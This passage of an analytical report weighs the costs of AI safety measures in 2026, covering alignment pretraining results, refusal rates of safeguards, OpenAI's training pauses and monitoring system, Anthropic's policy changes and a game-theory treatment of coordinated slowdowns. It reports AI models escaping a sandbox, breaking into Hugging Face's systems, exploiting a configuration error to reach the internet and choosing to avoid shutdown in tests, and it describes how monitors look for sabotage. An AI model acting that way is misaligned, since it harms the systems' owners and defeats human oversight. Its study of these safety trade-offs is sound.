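A developer might avoid some of these running costs by making the model better behaved from the start. In *Alignment Pretraining*, researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, including one whose training text included synthetic documents describing well-behaved AI systems, at about 1% of the total. They then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, one of them harmful but tempting, such as avoiding shutdown. The model trained without the extra documents chose the harmful action 45% of the time, and the model trained with them chose it 9% of the time. After the same post-training, and when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the first model chose it 34% of the time and the second 9%.

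The method needs no new software. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of pretraining gave most of the benefit, so a company could apply the method to a model it already has instead of training a new one. Each full training run in the study took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours.

The researchers reported an average loss of 2 to 4 percentage points across seven ability tests. Instruction-following did not suffer, but the safer model that saw the documents throughout training scored 74% on easy science questions, compared with 85% for the ordinary model. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, it scored 55%, compared with 66%. PIQA offers two options per question, so guessing would score about 50%, which the ordinary model beat by 16 points and the safer one by only 5.

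Some of this may be chance. The team couldn't afford to repeat the training runs, and it points out that earlier researchers had tuned the ordinary training data for several of these tests. Larger models might also lose less, as they did in Bai and colleagues' experiments with RLHF, but the team didn't train one.

### What a small average can hide

Anthropic's system cards from 2026 also present the cost as low or falling, but they mostly measure it in refusals. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 has "among the lowest over-refusal rates on benign requests of any recent model". In the card for Fable 5.1, it says that the model's safeguards raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, though they still trigger more often than Opus 5's. These comparisons between products don't establish that a model is as capable with its safeguards as without them, and for some subjects Anthropic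 doesn't want it to be. According to the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Fable's extra safeguards are meant to stop it from doing dangerous work in fields like biology and cybersecurity.

False alarms on Fable 5 do limited damage because a weaker model still answers the request. For biology, that model is now Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, argues that the cost is therefore small for most users. Anthropic was never going to offer them Mythos, so a customer who gets Opus for 5% of requests should compare that with getting Opus for all of them.

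A low overall refusal rate is reassuring if blocked requests are scattered at random, but less so for a biologist, because the classifiers are designed to detect biology-related content. Sharma and colleagues had already found that their chemical-weapons classifiers increased refusals more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic. A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals per million requests, and a few hundred chemists might account for most of them.

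Outside tests of Fable 5 suggest that the effect can be uneven. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that on Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents, Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of the tasks that the safeguards diverted to it, and the combined rate was 22.0%. The combined rate was less than a point below Fable's own, while the rate on diverted tasks was 5.2 points below it, though some of those tasks may have been harder to begin with. If the combined rate is a simple weighted average, the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks, compared with fewer than 5% of sessions in ordinary use, according to Anthropic.

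The same article reports a much larger loss on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Fable's score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank from second to 94th, but customers who ask only for help with spreadsheets would not notice the difference.

Anthropic has also deliberately made Claude less useful for some work, because it was worried about speeding up other AI developers. The Fable 5 card, as quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, describes measures that "limit Claude's effectiveness" for work on building advanced language models. According to a wiki summary of the card, Anthropic estimated that these measures affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the limits would affect at least 30% of their requests.

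## The view that the cost is large and worth paying

The savings described so far mostly concern safeguards on finished products. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began to describe the research time and computing they were giving up for safety while building their next models. Both called the loss substantial but said they were accepting it because AI was improving faster than their ability to control it. They argued that a developer that couldn't keep its safeguards ahead while working at full speed would have to slow down.

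### OpenAI stops some of its training

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's models escaped from a sandbox, an isolated test environment, while the company was testing their hacking skills. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. OpenAI responded by halting research runs in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools that reach the internet. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then decided case by case which other work could resume.

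A second problem followed on August 7. OpenAI had tested Astra, an unreleased model, and could not rule out that it had "critical" hacking ability, meaning that it could find and exploit serious flaws in well-defended systems on its own. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, required the company to slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards.

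OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, explained the company's response. For two weeks, OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt tasks and rewarding its successes. Staff used the time to strengthen the research systems, attack them to find weaknesses, and extend monitoring. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and OpenAI gave no start date. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued.

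OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports the only dollar figure, an estimate by outside experts that OpenAI had spent $4 million to $15 million on computing to investigate the hack. That is very little for a company that has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to infrastructure. If the burden was great, most of it was probably delay, because experiments had to wait while engineers rebuilt research systems. In mid-August, "a significant number" of Astra workloads were still waiting.

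Some of this expense would have arisen without any special concern for safety. A company whose software breaks into another firm's systems has to find out what happened and fix it, if only for legal reasons. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and Astra was not involved in the breach. The slowdown on Astra is therefore better evidence that OpenAI will make sacrifices for safety, because the company had promised it in advance and kept the promise when doing so became expensive. However, OpenAI was also rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023.

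The pause may also have helped OpenAI keep researchers. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* lists several recent departures from OpenAI's safety staff, including the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left without a pause. If so, keeping them offset part of the cost of the delay.

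### What the 20% covers

OpenAI's statement does include an estimate of monitoring overhead, "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". Inference compute is the computing used to produce a model's output, whether for customers or during training, when the model generates attempts at a task.

The monitoring starts with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use much more computing power. The investigators read the model's reasoning, when available, along with its actions and the whole sequence of events, looking for unauthorized access, data theft, sabotage and attempts to defeat safeguards. A likely violation of an important security boundary triggers an alert to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to stop the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the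 alarm is false. OpenAI had argued in 2025 that developers should accept some cost to keep a model's reasoning readable, because monitors like these depend on it.

The new rules cover reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and any use of Astra with tools. They leave out pretraining and most ordinary customer traffic. OpenAI has not disclosed what share of its computing it monitors, so nobody outside can calculate the overhead for the company as a whole. The formula is simple:

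company-wide overhead = 20% × monitored inference ÷ total computing

Suppose a company uses 1,000 units of computing a month (the numbers are invented). It uses 600 to serve customers, 250 for pretraining and other work the rules don't cover, and 150 for training and tests they do cover. Of those 150, 100 go to inference and 50 to updating the model's weights. Monitoring takes 20 units, equal to 20% of that inference and 2% of the company's total computing.

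eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* makes the overhead sound larger by comparing it to dedicating "a fifth of an advanced computing cluster" to monitoring. Even a cluster that ran nothing except monitored inference would spend only a sixth of its capacity that way, because every 100 units of inference would need 20 more for monitoring, and 20 is a sixth of 120.

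The estimate leaves out the staff who answer the alerts and the research time lost when a false alarm stops a run. OpenAI says the overhead varies substantially between workloads. The overhead may fall with further engineering, as it did for Anthropic's classifiers. But those classifiers look for a narrow range of dangerous content, while OpenAI's investigators have to judge whether a long series of actions is suspicious, which is probably harder to do with little overhead.

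A spokesperson said OpenAI would not pass the cost on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The overhead comes from internal research, so OpenAI had no obvious customer to bill. It could still recover the money later through its general prices, but it doesn't expect to make a profit until at least 2030, so investors are in effect paying until then.

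### The September pause

OpenAI stopped again on September 20. One of its research models had exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This time the company halted both training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1, as it explains in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

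The public learned of the pause on September 25, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites during the summer. In *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Condon (2026) reports that OpenAI promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to have to "hit pause" again.

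OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, which may set the company back more than the eleven days. The models can't practise on the real websites that many customers will want them to use, so the company would have to build realistic substitutes or accept a model with less practice on such sites.

Like the July halt, this one followed a failure of OpenAI's own security. It shows that OpenAI will give up training time after something has gone wrong, but a pause before any incident would be stronger evidence of restraint. Even so, OpenAI could have fixed the configuration error and let the other runs continue.

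### Anthropic changes its position

Anthropic at first said that a pause on its most capable models would be unnecessary as long as it followed the safeguards in its risk report. It said this on August 14, four days before OpenAI's statement. Axios called the contrast "a bit of a script flip", since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two in public.

Both positions could have been reasonable. If Anthropic had already spent enough on safeguards, it would have had less need to stop. But it had also had security failures during tests, when staff accidentally left its models connected to the internet and the models gained unauthorized access to outside systems.

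By November, Anthropic had decided that its safeguards weren't good enough for the next generation of models. Amodei announced on November 30 that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. He adds that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the delay. The August statement was about models Anthropic already had, so the November announcement doesn't strictly contradict it.

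Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, about 23% of a six-month lead, and about 12% of a 12-month lead.

How much a company loses by slowing down depends on what its rivals do in the meantime. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post noted that OpenAI had slowed down by a similar amount that autumn because of its safety problems. If both companies lose six weeks, neither falls behind the other, but both earn revenue later and lose some of their lead over everyone else.

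Another commenter asked how anyone could tell a real pause from "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and been about to use its computing power for post-training, in which case the delay would have cost little. A third thought an employee would expose the company if its public claim were false. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing its original schedule and how it used the computing power it had reserved.

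*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that make its models more capable to projects such as alignment. This would be harder than the delay to explain as a normal gap between training runs. The reassignment could also outlast the delay, which ends when training starts. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using each major new model to help improve its successors, which will add a little more delay.

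How significant a six-week delay seems also depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. Amodei thinks that with the right choices, developers can make the risks "very small". On that view, a few weeks of better security and alignment work could make a real difference. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that careful engineering deals with most of the problems of today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. If he is right, the delay could be expensive for Anthropic and still add very little safety.

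### The sacrifices Amodei lists

The November essay links to an October 21 post by Amodei as evidence that Anthropic has often given up revenue and much of its lead. Amodei was replying to Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticized the company over a leaked draft of an AI safety bill. In the post, Amodei listed nine decisions from the past year that he said had been costly to Anthropic and good for safety.

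The clearest example is Anthropic's delayed release of Mythos, then its most capable class of model. The company had these models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. In the meantime it gave access only to selected partners, who used the models to protect software against attack. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," Amodei wrote, as quoted in *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). The lead was short, since by October Anthropic was saying that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

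The second example is Anthropic's biology safeguards. Amodei says they are so strict that biologists joke about them and competitors use them as a selling point against Anthropic. This is evidence of lost business, although it comes from Anthropic itself. Anthropic also turned away companies under Chinese control.

Several of the other decisions hurt Anthropic politically. It supported SB 53, California's AI safety law, when Amodei says regulation was very unpopular. It also backed controls on exports to China, clashed with the Pentagon, and published a policy essay. The list ends with the company's long safety reports and its contribution of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

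These are real expenses, but not all of them are strictly safety costs. The Mythos delay and the biological safeguards fit that description well. The reports contribute to safety less directly, by letting outsiders check the company's work. Supporting a law might make the whole industry safer without affecting Claude, and a gift of stock may have nothing to do with how any model behaves.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that the decisions came "at substantial cost" and doesn't regard them as schemes. But he thinks other legitimate considerations, some not obvious to the public, forced Anthropic to make several of them. If a company had no real alternative, outsiders can infer less from its decision about how much it would sacrifice for safety.

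Calvin had listed evidence to the contrary, including $500 billion in computing deals, a team designing custom chips, and heavy use of computing to speed up AI research. Calvin also objected that the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei described the computing deals and the chip team as ordinary business that predated the call for pacing, and defended the policy change as necessary for flexibility.

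The two lists are hard to compare because most of the items have no dollar figure. Amodei could be right that Anthropic has given up a lot for safety, and Calvin could be right that it has spent far more on going faster. The policy change also matters for the future, because under the new version a delay like the one in November is Anthropic's choice, and it could choose differently next time.

### The loss of government business

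Outsiders can check one item on Amodei's list in public records. Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, use its models for every lawful purpose, because that could include mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The department also designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk".

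Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that in August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. A divided appeals court upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the dispute could damage its reputation and lead customers to delay or cancel purchases.

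The court also released emails between Amodei and Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Pentagon. In *Anthropic*, Constantin (2026) writes that the emails show the two sides were fighting over restrictions on the models' use, not access to them. This supports the company's account of why it lost the work.

The Chinese business site Huxiu's profile *Anthropic：嘴上安全，心里生意？* ("Anthropic: Safety on Its Lips, Business in Its Heart?", 2026) puts the lost contract at $200 million and the company's annualized revenue at $9 billion at the end of 2025 and more than $60 billion by September 2026. Even if paid in a single year, the contract would have equaled about 2% of the first revenue figure and 0.3% of the second. The order to every federal agency and the designation could cost much more, since other customers may avoid a supplier that the government calls a risk. But the dispute did not stop Anthropic's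 expansion, as its revenue grew more than sixfold over the period.

Some people would not call this a safety cost, because Anthropic's refusal restricted what a customer could do with Claude without making the model any safer. The government could reply that elected officials, not a supplier, should decide which lawful uses are acceptable. Thompson (2026) is similarly sceptical, arguing in *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it license to favour its business aggressively and even challenge the government.

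The two refused uses also raise different concerns. A model controlling a weapon could kill the wrong people by mistake, which is a safety problem in the ordinary sense. The objection to mass surveillance concerns civil liberties, and it applies even if the system works as the customer intended. Both could count as safety concerns if safety includes preventing misuse, as it does when companies block help with biological weapons.

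If the government had simply bought from another supplier, the refusal would have cost Anthropic only the value of the contract. The rest of the loss came from the government's response, which the district court considered unlawful. Anthropic still took a loss by keeping its restrictions, but the same decision might have led to a much smaller one under another government.

### OpenAI's pledge of computing

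Companies have also pledged resources to safety in advance, and the best-known pledge turned out badly. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out, within four years, how to control AI much smarter than people. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who had written the analysis of alignment taxes a year earlier. The company pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort over the four years.

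Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to the amount of compute it was promised and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

That August, after US senators had asked about the pledge, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources "to safety efforts across the entire company". People had read the original pledge as a promise to the superalignment team, but safety work anywhere in OpenAI could count towards Altman's version.

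The two pledges also differ in amount. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing by July 2023, the original pledge would be worth 20 units, or an average of 5 a year for four years. If it later used 200 units in a single year, 20% of that would be 40 units, compared with 5 under the original pledge. Altman's wording could therefore commit the company to much more computing, but it would also let the company count work it needed to do anyway to release its products.

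The monitoring OpenAI introduced in August 2026 might count as well. It is a safety effort and uses a lot of computing, but it covers models OpenAI is already building, whereas the superalignment team was supposed to find ways of controlling models that did not yet exist. A company could meet a broad target for safety computing through monitoring alone and still leave that research short of chips, as Leike said his team had been.

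## The view that no company can bear the cost alone

A company can agree that safety is worth a large sacrifice and still decline to make it because its rivals might not. Safety work takes computing power, staff and months of time, so a company falls behind if it does this work and its rivals don't. Customers and investors move to the faster rivals, and the most advanced models then come from developers who spend less on safety. The careful company also loses influence over industry standards and revenue it could have spent on safety research. As a result, the world may end up in more danger than if the company had never slowed down.

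The reasoning predates the events of 2026. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes an earlier paper by Amanda Askell and others. Askell, who has worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and her co-authors called the race to the bottom on safety "a collective action problem", in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each party thinks it is better off not cooperating. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs figure of more than $7 trillion in AI spending over five years, and notes that the leading developers have to outpace their competitors to profit from it.

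### A game with two companies

Whether the argument holds depends on the size of a few quantities, as a simple game with invented numbers shows. Companies A and B each choose to pay for a safety measure or skip it. Each would be worth 10 if safety were free and nothing went wrong. The measure costs 2. If only one company pays, business worth 3 moves from it to the other. Each company that skips the measure creates an accident risk with an expected cost of 3 to itself and 3 to its rival. The table gives A's payoff first, then B's.

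| | B pays | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A pays | 8, 8 | 2, 10 |
| A skips | 10, 2 | 4, 4 |

If company B pays for safety, company A gets 8 by paying and 10 by skipping. If B skips, A gets 2 by paying and 4 by skipping. A does better by skipping either way, and so does B, so both skip and get 4 each, when they would have got 8 each if both had paid. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses that term for the AI companies' position.

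Let c be the cost of the measure, g the business that moves, and r the expected loss that each careless company imposes on itself and on its rival. Whatever B does, A gains c + g by skipping and loses r. If both companies skip, each saves c but loses 2r. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when

c/2 < r < c + g

With c = 2 and g = 3, that means any r between 1 and 5. Other values, or a different kind of risk, produce a different game:

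| Assumption | Both pay | Only A pays | Only A skips | Both skip | Best choice for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low danger (r = 0.5) | 8 | 4.5 | 12.5 | 9 | Skip, with no regrets |
| High danger (r = 6) | 8 | −1 | 7 | −2 | Pay, whatever B does |
| One careless company is enough to cause the whole loss of 6 | 8 | −1 | 7 | 4 | Do what B does |

Game theorists call the last case an assurance game. Each company is willing to take safety measures if it is confident that the other will too, so reliable inspections might be enough to get them to cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company would gain by breaking the agreement even if it knew the other was keeping it, so the agreement also needs penalties. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause "if other developers at or near the frontier also did so" in a way it could verify. That offer makes most sense if the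 company thinks it is in an assurance game.

If safety work paid for itself, c + g would be negative and a company would pay for the work regardless of the danger. Cheaper safeguards reduce c, but they don't reduce g if customers leave because a model is released late.

The payoffs include only the companies' own losses. A model that helped someone spread a disease could do far more damage to the public than to its developer, so r may be low even when the danger to society is high. Legal liability would raise r by making developers pay for more of the harm. Mills reports that President Trump and others point to civil or criminal liability as a reason to expect safe products.

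The game also doesn't show whether total risk rises when only one company pays for safety. Suppose a careful and a careless company each have half the market. The careful one creates 1 unit of risk for each tenth of the market it holds, and the careless one creates 3, so total risk is 5 + 15 = 20. The careful company then halves its risk per tenth, but the cost reduces its share from five tenths of the market to two, and the careless company takes the rest. Total risk rises to (2 × 0.5) + (8 × 3) = 25. If the careful company had lost only one tenth, total risk would have stayed at 20, and if it had lost less, total risk would have fallen. Anyone claiming that restraint backfires therefore needs evidence of how much business would move and how much riskier the rival is.

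### How rivals entered the safety frameworks

OpenAI wrote the argument into its safety policy in April 2025. The company explained in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Under the *Preparedness Framework* itself, OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that a rival has done so. It may then lower its own safeguards against that type of danger only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, it publicly acknowledges the change, and its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's.

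Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. The last condition would stop two companies with the same rule from driving each other's safeguards down, since neither could set its own below the other's. But OpenAI could still lower its safeguards almost to the level of a company with very weak ones. The condition about overall risk may not help much either, because once one dangerous system is on the market, a second may add little risk.

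Rivals can also influence OpenAI's routine decisions. When its safety group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", whether or not the company invokes the clause. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) examined which actions the policy demands and which it only encourages or allows. They concluded that it doesn't guarantee any risk mitigation practices. OpenAI has since written a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European law, but says it will keep using the older policy.

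Google DeepMind's language is milder. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes how the framework pairs each dangerous ability with a recommended level of security. According to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*, the company's researchers wrote that these recommendations are effective only if the whole industry adopts them. Strong security at one company does little good if thieves can steal a similar model from another. Google DeepMind's statement concerns how well the measures work, whereas OpenAI's clause allows the company to relax them.

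Anthropic's policy always let the company loosen its restrictions in response to rivals, though few people noticed. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces this exception to the 2023 version, which allowed it only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended the exception to cases where any developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. This exception was in a footnote, while the opening of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate protection.

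In February 2026, Anthropic moved the exception into the main text of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| Commitment | Before February 2026 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
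| Pause if safeguards are inadequate | Implied for any potentially catastrophic model, subject to the footnote | Only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Security strong enough to stop theft by governments | Required at a higher danger level | Recommended for the industry |
| A case that the risks of automated AI research are acceptable | Promised once a model could do an entry-level researcher's job | Recommended for the industry, at a higher threshold |
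| Existing protections against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Required, whatever rivals do |

Both situations in the first row involve models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. Anthropic also promises to copy a rival's better safeguard where it can do so at similar cost, but this doesn't necessarily involve any delay.

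That leaves out the case Anthropic rewrote the policy to address, in which a careless competitor is close behind. The company feared that if it paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", though it acknowledged that "this situation has not yet arisen". The new policy does make it harder to use rivals as an excuse. If Anthropic goes ahead largely because other companies' models pose similar risks, its board and an independent oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk assessment. The July revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) kept the appendix on competitors.

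Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons when it announced the change. It said that tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a danger threshold, which weakened the case for asking others to act, and that governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. It also said that it had met its existing standard at "reasonable costs", but that a higher one might be impossible for a single company to meet. The research organisation RAND had judged that the strictest security level, meant to stop the most capable governments, was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

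Williams and Freund agree that the collective action problem is real, but think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A company that breaks a promise to pause attracts more scrutiny than one that publishes a report admitting high risk. A pause would also have been a credible warning that might have pushed others to act. They argue that if regulation is the answer, Anthropic should campaign harder for it. They also think the company could have made more promises that don't depend on anyone else, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, and they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

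They viewed the policy even more positively after studying it than they had at first. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. The old rules also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards. The training delay in November suggests that Anthropic will sometimes make sacrifices for safety without a binding promise, but it doesn't show how the company would act with a careless rival close behind.

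### Asking for a way to slow down together

By the summer of 2026, many people inside the companies were making the same argument in public. On July 28, employees of the leading developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and counts 1,224 signatures. The signers warned that AI research might soon be automated and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development.

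The signers wanted the ability to slow down later but did not call for a slowdown at that point, which allowed people with very different views of the danger to sign. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and senior researchers at Google DeepMind and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. In an early count, the signers made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, thought the letter was "softpedaling" the risk that AI could wipe out humanity.

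*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) developed the coordination argument in September by proposing three steps. The first, and the only one Anthropic could take alone, was to give outside evaluators access much like an employee's so that they could check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments. The second was for AI companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and the third was an agreement between governments, including authoritarian ones. Amodei thought coordinated pacing could allow more time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In the game, if every company pays for safety, none loses business to another and g disappears.

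The middle step may be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against their harms, but they automatically condemn some types, including agreements to limit output. Felstead points out that a coordinated pause looks much like one of these, since competitors would agree to stop developing and releasing products.

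The details that would make a pause work also make it legally risky. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement to prosecute, but no company can hold the others to a pause. Firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating would be evidence of an agreement. Felstead describes a middle option in which each company signs a separate contract with a shared auditor that runs tests and triggers pauses. This would be easier to defend legally, but one company's failed test would still delay another company's products.

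A safety justification might not persuade a court. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected the defence as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) thinks a court might be more sympathetic about catastrophic AI risks. But the prospect of years of litigation and triple damages could deter companies from an agreement to pause that a court would eventually have upheld. Felstead argues that fear of antitrust action may also discourage joint safety testing and information sharing.

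Clearer guidance from regulators would help, and a law requiring companies to stop at certain thresholds would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies obeying a law are not conspiring. Amodei wanted the government to grant waivers. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few commercially aligned companies shouldn't write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

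Altman's response weakens the claim that the law is the main obstacle. According to Huamani and Chan (2026) in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, he said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. He also said that safety measures have "significant costs" and that pacing would be worth it. Antitrust law restricts agreements between companies but leaves each free to spend more on its own safeguards.

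### What happened to companies that slowed down

Before 2026, almost no evidence was available to test the argument. In 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, and no company paused. Felstead argues that this was because none could be confident the others would follow. Amodei argues instead that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones available then. If he is right, the companies' refusal is weak evidence that competition kept them from pausing.

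The clearest later case is Anthropic's delay in releasing Mythos, which Amodei believes lost the company much of its lead. Yet in mid-September, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described Anthropic as "currently winning that AI race", with two profitable quarters in a row and a stock market listing on the way. However, Anthropic had delayed only the release, while continuing to develop new models, and it might have been further ahead without the delay.

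OpenAI's pauses in August and September are harder to interpret. Huamani and Chan report that the company was delaying its stock market listing until at least 2027 while it continued its safety work. Anthropic filed for its listing in October. The delay could hurt OpenAI competitively, since a listing raises money for computing. But Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI among new business customers by March, months before OpenAI stopped any training, so safety can't explain the whole gap between them.

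Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay lasts until January 2027, too late to have affected its standing in 2026. It may set the company back by less than six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, used a model of AI progress to estimate that the delay would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is somewhat too low. By the same model, Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models for AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout. These figures measure progress towards dangerous AI, not sales, but they suggest that a company can stop one training run for weeks without falling weeks behind.

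Rivals have followed some of these steps. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with similar policies. When Amodei promised access for outside evaluators in September, Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. Neither step requires a company to delay a model. The evidence that rivals follow each other's pauses is weaker, since Anthropic didn't join OpenAI's pause in August and Amodei gave other reasons for the delay in November.

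No company in these cases has clearly lost its position because it slowed down. But there are few cases, and the longest lasted about four months. Demand for AI was growing so quickly that a company could lose ground to a rival and still report record sales. The fear of losing to China also concerns later years, when Chinese developers may have caught up. Axios reports that American companies and policymakers worry about Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and no company or government can recall.

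### Stopping without the others

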